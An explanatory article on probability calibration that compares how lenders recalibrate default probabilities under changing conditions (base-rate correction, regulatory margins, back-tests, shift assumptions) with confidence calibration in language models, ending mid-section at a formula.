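# Recalibrating probabilities after conditions change: do credit-scoring methods work for language-model confidence?

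## What is calibration, and what can change over time?

Credit models and language models both assign probabilities to outcomes that nobody knows yet. A lender's model may give a loan a 5% probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a set period, usually one year. A chatbot may report 90% confidence in an answer, which users read as the probability that the answer is correct. A single loan or answer can't show whether the probability was right, because some borrowers with a 5% PD will default and some answers with 90% confidence will be false. The probabilities have to be checked across a group. If they are right, about 5 in 100 loans with a 5% PD should default within that period, and about 90 in 100 answers with 90% confidence should be correct.

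Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as a condition that must hold for every p between 0 and 1:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Real systems are often poorly calibrated. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and it was right on 85% of those answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro most often reported 100 and was right on 79%. In lending, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models to predict default using the online platform LendingClub's 2013 loans, then applied them to its 2016 loans. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and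 the predicted probabilities no longer matched how often borrowers defaulted.

Recalibration corrects such numbers without retraining the model. In the standard version, an analyst collects newer cases with known outcomes and fits a simple map, called the calibrator, from the model's original score to a corrected probability. According to *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025), credit-risk researchers have worked for twenty years or more on a harder version, in which they know the new default rate but not who will default.

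### Calibration and ranking

A model can rank cases perfectly and still get every probability wrong. Suppose a model gives 80 of 100 loans a probability of default (PD) of 10% and the other 20 a PD of 20%. All 80 borrowers in the first group repay, and all 20 in the second default. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case (here, a default) scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The AUC here is 1, the best possible value, even though the two groups defaulted at rates of 0% and 100%, far from the predicted 10% and 20%.

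A rule that replaced the model and gave every loan the base rate (the overall share of positive cases), here 20%, would be perfectly calibrated. But it would be useless for choosing between borrowers, with an AUC of 0.5.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when the probabilities drift if their order stays the same. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a medical case where this mattered in *Calibration*. Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk had nearly the same AUC, 0.771 and 0.776, in a test on 2 million patients, but the one with the higher AUC overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other would select 206. A lender that sets interest rates from PDs is exposed to the same problem.

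### How to measure miscalibration

A reliability diagram shows how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. An analyst sorts cases into bins by stated probability and plots each bin's observed frequency against its average stated probability. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal. When the probabilities express confidence in answers, bins below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a few cases.

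Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n cases in total and nₘ in bin m,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |observed frequencyₘ − average stated probabilityₘ|

For the 100 loans above, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.24. The absolute value discards the direction of the error, which a lender would want to know. An ECE of 0.10 could come from a model that overstates every probability by ten percentage points or from one that understates every probability by the same amount.

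The result also depends on the bins. For one set of GPT-5.2 answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.051 with ten bins of equal count, 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.102 with twenty bins of equal width. Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel, and narrow bins contain few cases each. Language models make this worse because they reuse a few round numbers. In the same study, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the confidence values it reported. Equal-count bins help somewhat. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) found that measures using them ranked competing calibrators more consistently, as the number of bins varied, than measures using equal-width bins. But according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can consistently estimate the squared version of ECE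 from finite data without assumptions about those data.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular data, and the one that always predicts the base rate had the best average rank on an ECE-based measure.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

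Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In expectation only the true probabilities minimise it, so nobody can improve it by shading a forecast. Its weakness is that it mixes calibration with ranking. In the loan example the model with the wrong PDs scores 0.136, while the perfectly calibrated 20% rule scores 0.160, which is worse. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the standard decomposition:

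Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Reliability is the calibration error. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies at different scores spread around the base rate, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Scores from different periods are therefore hard to compare, because a change in the base rate can change the score even when calibration stays the same. A forecast that always equals the current default rate would have scored 0.132 on LendingClub's 2013 loans and 0.179 on its 2016 loans, with perfect calibration in both years.

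Medical statisticians prefer two numbers that show the direction of the error. Both use log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), the scale on which most calibrators work. The analyst regresses the outcome on the model's log-odds:

log-odds of the outcome = α + β · (log-odds from the model)

The calibration intercept α should be 0, and a negative value means the model overstates risk on average. The calibration slope β should be 1, and a value below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. The usual procedure, which *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026) describes in full, estimates the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, then estimates the slope in a separate regression. Other papers estimate both at once, in which case the intercept measures the average error only if the slope is 1.

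Van Calster and colleagues report that a coronary disease model had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept means that, overall, the odds of disease were about a third of those the model predicted.

A model can overstate every log-odds by the same amount and still have a slope of exactly 1, so the slope alone can't show that a model is calibrated. Yet *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) reports that 30 of the 40 papers it reviewed interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration. Even when the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, the curve can still bend away from the diagonal in the middle, which is a reason to draw the diagram as well.

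### The three standard calibrators

Platt scaling fits two parameters, a and b, on held-out cases with known outcomes. It turns a raw score z, such as the model's log-odds, into the corrected probability

q = σ(a·z + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The constant b shifts all log-odds by the same amount. Setting b to log 2 doubles the odds, so 5% becomes 9.5% and 90% becomes 94.7%. The factor a multiplies the log-odds. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, 90% falls to 75% and 5% rises to about 19%. Lenders often fix a at 1 and adjust only b to match a new default rate.

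Temperature scaling fits one parameter. A classifier with several possible answers produces a raw score, or logit, for each of them, and the method divides all the logits by the same temperature T > 0 before turning them into probabilities:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 reduces confidence by pulling the probabilities together. With only two outcomes, the method is Platt scaling with b = 0 and a = 1/T, so it leaves 50% unchanged and moves probabilities above and below 50% in opposite directions. That suits a model that is overconfident in both directions, but it is a poor correction when every PD is too low. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model makes no errors on the fitting data, the best-fitting temperature is zero and the calibrator pushes every confidence to 100%. This can happen by chance when the model is accurate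 and the sample is small.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It fits a step function f that never decreases and minimises the squared error Σᵢ (f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)². The standard algorithm sorts the cases by score and starts with each case as its own step. Wherever a step is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and averages their outcomes, until no such pair is left. The number of parameters is the number of steps that remain, so it varies with the data. On the 100 loans above, isotonic regression would map 10% to 0% and 20% to 100%, which corrects every probability.

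None of the three methods can reverse the order of two cases when it works on one score per case. Temperature scaling divides by a positive number, which preserves order. Platt scaling also preserves order as long as a is positive, which it is whenever higher scores go with more positive outcomes in the fitting data. Isotonic regression can create ties but no reversals. Recalibration therefore cannot fix a score that ranks cases badly. The exception for language models is temperature scaling on a full set of logits, which keeps the order of the options within one question but can change which of two questions gets the higher confidence. Suppose a model gives three options 60%, 20% and 20% on one question, and 51%, 49% and almost nothing on another. With T = 2, the top confidences become about 46% and 50%, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

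Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling the standard choice for neural networks, although Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. Guo's team showed that the image and text classifiers of the time were mostly overconfident and that fitting one parameter corrected most of the miscalibration. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. A more general version of Platt scaling, with 10,100 parameters fitted on 5,000 images, raised it to 25.5%.

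Recalibration does not always help, even on data similar to the data used to fit it. In the tabular comparison by Manokhin and Grønhaug, Platt scaling improved log-loss, which heavily penalizes confident errors, in 49.8% of cases. Isotonic regression made log-loss slightly worse on average. Part of the harm may come from holding back data to fit the calibrator, which leaves less for training the model.

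### What can change after the fit

Guo and colleagues assume in all their results that the fitting data and the later data come from the same distribution. Deployment can break that assumption in three ways.

Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the probability of the outcome for each kind of case stays the same. For example, a lender might start to accept more self-employed applicants, whose default rate has not changed. Similarly, a chatbot's users might ask more legal questions and fewer programming questions, while its accuracy on each subject stays the same.

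Label shift is a change in the base rate that leaves the positive cases and the negative cases each looking as they did before. A recession causes label shift if more borrowers default, but those who default and those who repay each have the same spread of incomes and debts as before. The same would happen to a chatbot if a new help page led users to stop asking it a random half of the questions it used to answer correctly. Its accuracy would fall, but its correct answers and its wrong answers would each look as they did before.

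Concept drift is a change in the probability of an outcome for the same kind of case. For example, when interest rates rise, borrowers with variable-rate loans default more often than identical applicants did a year earlier. When an election replaces a head of government, a chatbot's confident answer about who holds the office becomes false.

These changes can be hard to tell apart. In the LendingClub data, Shoeibi and colleagues found that the ranking held up from 2013 to 2016 and that adding one constant to every log-odds removed most of the miscalibration. That pattern fits label shift, but they conclude that the cause cannot be identified from the data and argue that no single metric can distinguish the possible causes.

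For a calibrator, what matters is a narrower condition, stable conditional calibration: the share of positive outcomes at each score is the same when the calibrator is used as when it was fitted. In symbols, for every score s,

P(positive | score = s) at use = P(positive | score = s) at fitting

A calibrator can correct even a badly wrong score, as long as the score stays wrong in the same way. Concept drift and label shift usually break this condition. Suppose 8 of every 10 answers with 90% confidence were correct, so the calibrator maps 90% to 80%. After the help page removes half of the correct ones, 4 of the remaining 6 are correct, or 67%, but the calibrator still gives 80%.

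Covariate shift is harmless if the score already captures everything that matters about a case, but often the score leaves something out. Suppose answers with 90% confidence are correct 95% of the time on programming and 65% on law. With equal numbers of each, the calibrator again maps 90% to 80%. If law grows to four fifths of these answers, their actual accuracy drops to 71%, although the model is no worse at either subject.

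Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large test of calibrators under shift. They fitted temperature scaling on ordinary validation data and then distorted the test data. On CIFAR-10, a similar photograph set with ten classes, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling reduced the median ECE across the corrupted sets from 0.127 to 0.049, and the upper quartile from 0.288 to 0.180. The remaining errors were still many times larger than the values below 0.01 that Guo's team had reached on clean CIFAR-10 images. On advertising data, where Ovadia's team replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values, temperature scaling increased the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

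Those shifts were artificial. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used real ones, such as new hospital scanners and new locations, and trained 420 models on eight tasks. Calibrators designed for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones. For single models, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task to the data used to fit the calibrator. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on data like the original.

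## How do lenders recalibrate a default model?

Lenders have a standard procedure for correcting PDs, and European Union law requires much of it for large banks. If its supervisor approves, a bank can use its own PDs to calculate how much capital it must hold against its loans, so PDs that are too low leave it with too little capital. The European Central Bank (ECB) reports that the banks it supervises directly used internal models for about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposure as of June 2024.

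The bank converts each borrower's score into a probability of default (PD), chooses a target default rate and adjusts the PDs to match it. It then adds a safety margin and compares the resulting PDs with later defaults. If the two differ too much, the bank recalibrates again or builds a new model.

### From score to rating grade

Many consumer lenders use scorecards, which add up points for facts such as income and missed payments. Jung, Thomas and So, in *When to Rebuild or When to Recalibrate Scorecards*, relate the score s to the log-odds by a straight line:

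log(P(repay | s) / P(default | s)) = a + b·s

These are the odds of repayment, so a higher score means a safer borrower. Solving for the probability of default gives

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(a + b·s))

In January 2002, a portfolio of two million credit cards had an estimated intercept a of −1.47 and slope b of 0.0269. With those values, a score of 200 meant log-odds of 3.91, or about 50 customers who repaid for every one who defaulted, which is a probability of default (PD) of 2.0%.

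Banks usually sort borrowers into rating grades and give everyone in a grade the same PD. One grade might hold all borrowers with PDs between 1.5% and 2.5%. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed guidance for banks and their supervisors, treats ranking and calibration as separate jobs. Under the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), a bank first develops a model that ranks borrowers by risk, then calibrates it so that the PDs match a long-run default rate. (LGD, or loss given default, is the share of a loan that the lender loses when the borrower defaults.)

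Calibration must not change the order of borrowers, except within a grade. But a bank may divide its portfolio into segments with clearly different risk and calibrate each one separately. The guidelines allow this to change the relative order of borrowers from different segments.

### The target default rate

A bank needs PDs for its current borrowers now, but a one-year PD takes a year to check. Although the bank can't know which borrowers will default, it often has a usable estimate of how many will. Individual misfortunes such as illness average out over thousands of borrowers, and past default rates and economic forecasts indicate the overall level. Tasche notes that banks sometimes deliberately use a high estimate, because a regulator requires caution or because they want to see how their loans would fare in a recession.

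For capital purposes, EU banks must base PDs on long-run averages of one-year default rates rather than just a forecast for next year. This requirement is in Article 180 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024), now in force, amended that article. It brings into EU law the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 2017 agreement that completed Basel III, the international standard for bank capital.

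To calculate a one-year default rate, the bank counts the borrowers who are not in default at the start of the year, then finds the share of them who default at least once during the year. The bank keeps borrowers in the count even if they repay early or it sells their loans, so that these departures do not change the rate.

The long-run average is the plain average of these yearly rates. Each borrower has equal weight, whatever the loan size. The data must cover at least five years, or longer if the bank has older data that are still relevant, and must include a representative mix of good and bad years. If the yearly rates were 1.2%, 1.0%, 1.1%, 3.2% and 1.5%, the average would be 1.6%. Without the 3.2% year, it would be 1.2%, and the bank would hold capital against a quarter fewer defaults.

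The EBA guidelines on adjusting this average lean towards caution. A bank must adjust it if the data contain too few bad years, while adjusting for too many is optional and allowed only where default rates have moved with the economy. If the adjusted figure is below the average of all observed years, the bank must compare it with that average and the average of the last five years, and justify why it is below the higher of the two.

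Before the amendment, banks could give recent years more weight for retail loans, such as mortgages and credit cards, if recent data predicted losses better. The amended article no longer contains the sentence that allowed this, but the EBA guidelines, which predate the amendment, still describe the option.

Lenders call a PD for current conditions point-in-time and a PD averaged over the economic cycle through-the-cycle. In the example above, the average PD of 1.6% would have matched the default rate over the five years together but been miscalibrated in every individual year. It would have been half the actual rate in the bad year and too high in each of the others. A lender that sets this year's interest rates needs the point-in-time PD, while a regulator may prefer through-the-cycle PDs so that capital requirements do not jump whenever the economy weakens.

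Most rating systems are somewhere in between. The PD of each grade is a long-run average, but borrowers can move between grades. If ratings respond strongly to the economy, a recession moves many borrowers into worse grades and raises the portfolio's average PD, although no grade's PD has changed. If ratings respond weakly, borrowers stay in their grades and the default rate within each grade rises instead. The amended regulation permits both. It requires ratings to use a horizon longer than one year, and it says business-cycle effects "may also be a driver" of moves between grades.

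### Moving the PDs to the target

Suppose a lender fitted its model when 1% of borrowers defaulted and now expects 5%. The simplest correction multiplies every borrower's probability of default (PD) by five. A PD of 2% becomes 10%, but a PD of 25% becomes an impossible 125%. Capping the result at 100% would treat that borrower's default as certain. Tasche points out that capping can also raise the AUC that the PDs imply, so the model seems to rank borrowers better even though no new information has been added.

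The base-rate correction avoids this by multiplying odds instead of probabilities. It follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the old default rate, and let L(x) be how many times more common the characteristics x are among defaulters than among borrowers who repay. Then

old odds of default = p/(1−p) × L(x)

Under label shift, defaulters and repayers each look as they did before, so L(x) stays the same. Only the first factor changes, from the old default rate p to the new one, q:

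new odds of default = q/(1−q) × L(x)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L(x), which the lender therefore never has to estimate:

new odds = old odds × (q/p) × (1−p)/(1−q)

If the overall default rate rises from 1% to 5%, the factor is 5 × 0.99/0.95 = 5.21. A borrower with a PD of 2% has odds of 0.0204. Multiplying by 5.21 gives 0.106, and converting back to a probability gives 0.106/1.106, or 9.6%.

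| Old PD | Multiplied by five | Base-rate correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 36.7% |
| 25% | 125% | 63.5% |

The two methods give nearly the same PDs for safe borrowers but different ones for risky borrowers. The base-rate correction can't raise a PD from below 100% to 100%, which Tasche says is why it is popular in credit risk. Statisticians have known a version of this correction for logistic regression since at least 1979.

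Multiplying every borrower's odds by 5.21 adds log 5.21, or 1.65, to their log-odds. The correction is therefore a form of intercept-only recalibration, which adds one constant to every log-odds so that the average PD matches the target.

In practice, the formula's constant may not bring the average PD to the target. Suppose a portfolio has 4,800 borrowers with a PD of 0.5% and 100 with a PD of 25%. The model predicts 24 defaults in the first group and 25 in the second, or 1% overall. Correcting for a new base rate of 5% raises the PDs to 2.6% and 63.5%, but their average is only 3.8%. This is because the formula assumes label shift, which would also have changed the mix of borrowers, so that a portfolio of this size would contain about 197 high-risk borrowers instead of 100.

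A lender whose mix has not changed in that way can search for the constant that makes the average PD of its current portfolio exactly 5%. Here the constant is 2.01, which multiplies the odds by 7.47 and gives PDs of 3.6% and 71%. Tasche shows that such a constant exists for any mix of borrowers, although the AUC that the PDs imply may change. Whether it is the right correction depends on why defaults rose, which the next section covers.

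Many other maps would also produce an average PD of 5%, and the choice between them affects how much capital the lender must hold. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises with the PD, but mostly more slowly as the PD gets higher. For the same average PD, a map that spreads borrowers further apart therefore tends to require less capital. Giving everyone a PD of 5% would require the most, and giving 5% of borrowers a PD of 100% and the rest zero would require the least. Tasche prefers maps that keep the AUC unchanged, so that recalibration does not make the model look better at ranking borrowers than it was.

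*Parametric methods for precision calibration of scoring models* (Pomazanov and Berezhnoy, 2024) describes a procedure with a similar aim. It sets both the intercept and the slope so that the average PD matches the target and the Gini coefficient implied by the PDs matches the one measured on past loans. The Gini coefficient, which lenders usually use to report ranking, is 2 × AUC − 1. Like the base-rate correction, this procedure needs no outcomes for the current borrowers.

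### Fitting on newer loans instead

A lender that can wait for outcomes can fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to recent loans. Fonseca and Lopes (2017), in *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling*, compared the two on 18 sets of consumer loans from banks, other lenders and online platforms. They trained each model on the earliest 60% of the loans, fitted the calibrator on the next 20% and tested it on the latest 20%. Unlike a random split, this ensured that the test loans were always newer than the loans used for fitting.

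Platt scaling barely changed logistic regression, which already assumes a straight line in log-odds. It helped random forests most, but it made about a quarter of them worse, along with slightly more than a quarter of the gradient-boosting models. Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees. Isotonic regression was generally better than Platt scaling, and it improved logistic regression on more than three quarters of the datasets. A likely reason is that isotonic regression fits a step function, which can correct a bend in the curve, while Platt scaling can only shift and tilt a line.

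Fonseca and Lopes measured the results with the Brier score. Since neither calibrator reverses the order of borrowers, most of any change in the score must come from calibration, not ranking. The main limitation is that the datasets covered only a few weeks to a few years, so the test provides little evidence about recessions. Typical datasets had tens of thousands of loans, and the risk that isotonic regression will fit noise is greater for a lender with far fewer defaults.

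### Margins of conservatism

The PD used to calculate capital is higher than the bank's best estimate. The amended regulation requires the bank to first correct known biases as far as it can, which can move the PD up or down. The bank must then add a margin of conservatism, which can only raise the PD, to cover errors that may remain.

Under the EBA guidelines, the margin is the sum of three amounts. The first covers flaws in data and methods, such as missing default dates. The second covers changes that past data do not reflect, such as looser lending standards or a new insolvency law. The third covers ordinary statistical error and must be above zero. If the long-run average is 1.6% and the amounts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, the final PD is 2.0%.

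A change to the scoring method can also increase the margin. Old and new scores may not mean the same thing, so the bank has to consider rescoring its past borrowers with the new method. If it cannot, it must assess the possible effects and add to the margin to cover them. The guidelines also require a plan to fix the underlying problems.

The ECB's guide to internal models (2026), updated in June, sets out how the ECB expects banks to apply the law. It still includes expectations on data quality, robustness tests and margins for default probabilities, according to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions.

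In addition to margins, regulators set a floor on the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models. After the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the Basel Committee found that these models tended to underestimate risk. Under Basel III, a bank's total requirement therefore cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give.

### Back-tests

A back-test compares PDs with the defaults that followed. The EBA guidelines require tests both for each grade and for the whole segment, because the average can be correct even when the PDs for individual grades are wrong. For example, a bank might overstate the risk of its best borrowers and understate the risk of its worst.

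Pomazanov and Berezhnoy describe a common version, the binomial test. For a grade with N borrowers, the bank calculates the highest number of defaults that would be unsurprising if the PD were right:

limit = N·PD + z·√(N·PD·(1−PD))

Here z is 1.645 for a 95% limit and 2.326 for a 99% limit. With 1,000 borrowers and a PD of 2%, the bank expects 20 defaults, and the limits are about 27 and 30. The grade is green with up to 27 defaults, yellow with 28 to 30 and red with 31 or more. A rating scale fails if at least three grades are red, or if at least five are yellow or red. It passes if no grade is red and at most two are yellow. Some tolerance is necessary because, on a scale of 20 grades with correct PDs, about one grade would exceed its 95% limit by chance.

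This test detects only underestimated risk. A bank that doubled every PD would pass more easily, although its calibration would be worse. Pomazanov and Berezhnoy calibrated a mortgage model with a logistic curve and found that the scale passed only when the average PD reached 3.46%, about seven times the target default rate of 0.48%. For consumer loans, the average PD had to reach 6.14%, against a target of 4.76%. The logistic curve was too low for some grades, and the only way to cover them was to raise the whole curve. The size of the data probably contributed, since with 2.4 million mortgage observations even a small error can exceed the test's limit. Pomazanov and Berezhnoy propose more flexible curves.

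The formula also treats defaults as independent. In a recession many borrowers get into trouble together, so a through-the-cycle PD can fail badly in one year without being wrong over the cycle. The EBA guidelines tell banks to take this into account when they interpret the results. This is reasonable, but a bank with a bad model can offer the same explanation, and a single year of data cannot refute it.

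### Recalibrate or rebuild?

European Commission rules (2022) require supervisors to press banks to adapt their models when circumstances change. A bank whose PDs have drifted can recalibrate, which takes little work, or rebuild the model, which requires new data, development and validation. Jung and colleagues count the failure to do either among the causes of the subprime mortgage crisis. They cite a US Securities and Exchange Commission report that found credit-bureau scorecards had aged between 2001 and 2006. The scorecards were not rebuilt until 2008.

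Their credit-card portfolio shows how a scorecard ages. Between January 2002 and December 2003 the intercept rose from −1.47 to 3.14, while the slope fell from 0.0269 to 0.0103. Putting these values into the PD formula gives:

| Score | PD, January 2002 | PD, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.8% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 280 | 0.23% | 0.24% |

No single constant could correct this, because the safest customers needed almost no change, while the odds of default at a score of 100 had fallen by about 95%. Platt scaling could correct the probabilities, because it also adjusts the slope. But the flatter slope meant that a 100-point difference now separated good customers from bad ones much less sharply, and only a new scorecard could restore that separation.

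Jung and colleagues model when rebuilding a scorecard is worth the cost. They describe a scorecard by its intercept, its slope and the cut-off score above which the lender accepts applicants. They treat recalibration as a change of cut-off, which has the same effect on accept-or-reject decisions as moving the intercept. Each month the intercept and slope drift at random around a trend, and the lender chooses to do nothing, change the cut-off or rebuild the scorecard. The model finds the choice that maximizes expected profit over time, after subtracting the cost of each action and giving later profits less weight.

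If the same score is becoming safer every month, the best cut-off can be one that accepts applicants who would lose the lender money today, because the lender then avoids the cost of changing the cut-off again soon. The lender rebuilds the model once the intercept or the slope falls below a limit, and the limit for each depends on the value of the other.

Jung and colleagues solved the model for 21 combinations of costs. Rebuilding was the best choice in 14% to 32% of the scorecard's possible states, and changing the cut-off was best in 66% to 84%. When the loss from a default was at its lowest, the lender rebuilt in 28% of states if a rebuild cost 30 times as much as a recalibration, and in 14% if it cost 180 times as much. Larger losses from defaults made rebuilding more attractive.

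Doing nothing was best in only about 2% of states, partly because the model assumes that recalibrating costs little compared with a default. It also assumes that the spread of applicants' scores never changes and that the lender knows the current intercept and slope. Real lenders learn those values only after enough borrowers have defaulted or repaid, so they may recalibrate to conditions that have already passed.

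## What must stay the same for a recalibration to be right?

Tasche (2025) shows that many different maps can bring a lender's average probability of default (PD) to its target default rate. A lender that chooses one of them makes an assumption about how its borrowers have changed.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, with 900 in a safe grade with a PD of 0.5% and 100 in a risky grade with a PD of 5.5%. The average PD is 1%, but the lender now expects 5% of borrowers, or 50, to default. Each of the four maps below raises the average PD to 5% and keeps the grades in order. The implied AUC is the AUC the lender would measure if the PDs were right.

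| Map | Safe grade | Risky grade | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old PDs | 0.5% | 5.5% | 0.727 |
| Multiply every PD by 5 | 2.5% | 27.5% | 0.737 |
| Multiply all odds by 5.70 | 2.8% | 24.9% | 0.710 |
| Keep the implied AUC | 2.6% | 26.6% | 0.727 |
| Add 4 percentage points | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.547 |

Adding four points would be about right if a flood ruined 4% of borrowers regardless of their grade. Multiplying by five would be right if every borrower had become five times as likely to default. The total number of defaults can't distinguish between these cases, since every map predicts 50. The number of defaults in each grade can, but the lender needs its PDs a year before it has those counts.

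### Every PD rises in proportion

Under pure covariate shift, each borrower's old PD is still right, and the average over the current portfolio is the new default rate, so the lender has nothing to correct. If that average misses the target, the lender can assume that everyone's risk has also changed by the same factor. This is scaled covariate shift:

new PD = c × old PD, where c = target default rate / average old PD of the current borrowers

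Besides producing PDs above 100%, this method has a less obvious flaw, which Tasche (2012), in *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration*, calls contamination. The old PDs depend on the old default rate, and scaling carries that dependence into the new period. In 2009, 3.99% of the companies rated by S&P defaulted, including 48% of those in the lowest grade. If the overall rate then doubled, scaling would double every PD and put the lowest grade at 97%, whereas the base-rate correction would put it at 66%.

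### Defaulters and repayers look as they did before

The base-rate correction assumes label shift. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the version for any number of classes. If class i had a share pᵢ in the old data and has a share qᵢ now, then

new P(i | x) = (qᵢ/pᵢ) · old P(i | x) / Σⱼ (qⱼ/pⱼ) · old P(j | x)

The formula multiplies each class's probability by that class's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It works only if the old probabilities were roughly right and the cases were selected by their class, not by their features. Some medical studies meet the second condition by design. Researchers may recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, train a model on them, and apply it to a population in which a much smaller share of people are sick.

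Nobody selects a lender's future borrowers by whether they will default, so for loans label shift is an empirical assumption. Under label shift, the default rate also determines the mix of borrowers, as the previous section showed. In the two-grade example, a default rate of 5% would require the risky grade to grow from 100 borrowers to 118.

The same logic lets an analyst estimate an unknown base rate from the new scores alone. Saerens and colleagues do this with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

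1. Correct every probability for the current estimate of the base rate, starting with the old one.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.

The algorithm repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. Suppose the risky grade grows to 166 borrowers and the safe grade shrinks to 834. The old PDs now average 1.3%. The algorithm corrects them for that base rate, averages them again, and eventually settles at 15.5%. That is the only default rate at which label shift would put 166 of 1,000 borrowers in the risky grade. But the lender could have produced the same scores by approving more risky applicants, which is covariate shift, and then the true default rate would be 1.3%.

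In tests by Saerens and colleagues, the algorithm estimated the class shares fairly closely. They trained a neural network on artificial data with two classes of equal size, then changed the shares in the test data. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, and when it was 90%, the average estimate was 85.6%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, the estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%. For the diabetes data, correcting with the estimated share raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% when they used the true share.

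These results show that the method works when its assumption holds. Saerens and colleagues created the shifts by choosing how many cases of each class to include, which guarantees label shift. They measured the classifier's accuracy, not the calibration of its probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts the algorithm among state-of-the-art methods, but notes that it is sure to find the true base rate only if the classifier was completely calibrated on the old data.

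Correcting for a change that has not happened can slightly reduce accuracy. In the artificial data, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.9% when the class shares had stayed equal. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether a new base rate fits the new cases significantly better than the old one. But the test assumes label shift. A lender whose only change was to approve more risky applicants could get a significant result and then apply the wrong correction.

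### The base rate and the mix both change

The lender with 100 risky borrowers and an expected default rate of 5% needs an assumption other than label shift or covariate shift alone. Label shift would require 118 risky borrowers, and covariate shift with an unchanged mix would leave the default rate at 1%. Factorizable joint shift allows both kinds of change. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026), any such shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

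In the example, a recession might first raise the default rate to 5.4% through label shift. The PDs of the two grades rise to 2.8% and 24.9%, and the risky grade grows to 120 borrowers. The lender then tightens its standards until only 100 risky borrowers remain. The PD of each grade does not change, but the average falls to 5%.

For two outcomes, the correction is

new odds = k × old odds

with k chosen so that the average PD of the current borrowers equals the target. Here k is 5.70, while the base-rate correction would use 5.21. This is the adjusted constant that a lender can search for when the standard formula misses its target, and factorizable joint shift is the assumption that justifies it. Label shift keeps L(x), the ratio that cancels out of the base-rate correction, fixed. Factorizable joint shift lets it change, but only by the same factor for everyone.

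Tasche (2022) proves in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* that exactly one such constant fits a given mix and target, as long as the old PDs differ between borrowers and none is 0% or 100%. Without a target, the problem has no unique solution. The assumption covers both label shift and covariate shift, so we can't determine how much of each has occurred from the new borrowers' features alone.

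Factorizable joint shift also excludes some changes. Suppose the mix of borrowers and the overall default rate stay the same, but risk moves from one kind of borrower to another. The only constant that fits is 1, so the lender would leave every PD unchanged, although many are now wrong.

### The ranking stays as good as it was

A weaker assumption is that borrowers with higher old PDs still have higher true PDs. The new PD is then some increasing function of the old one:

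new PD = φ(old PD)

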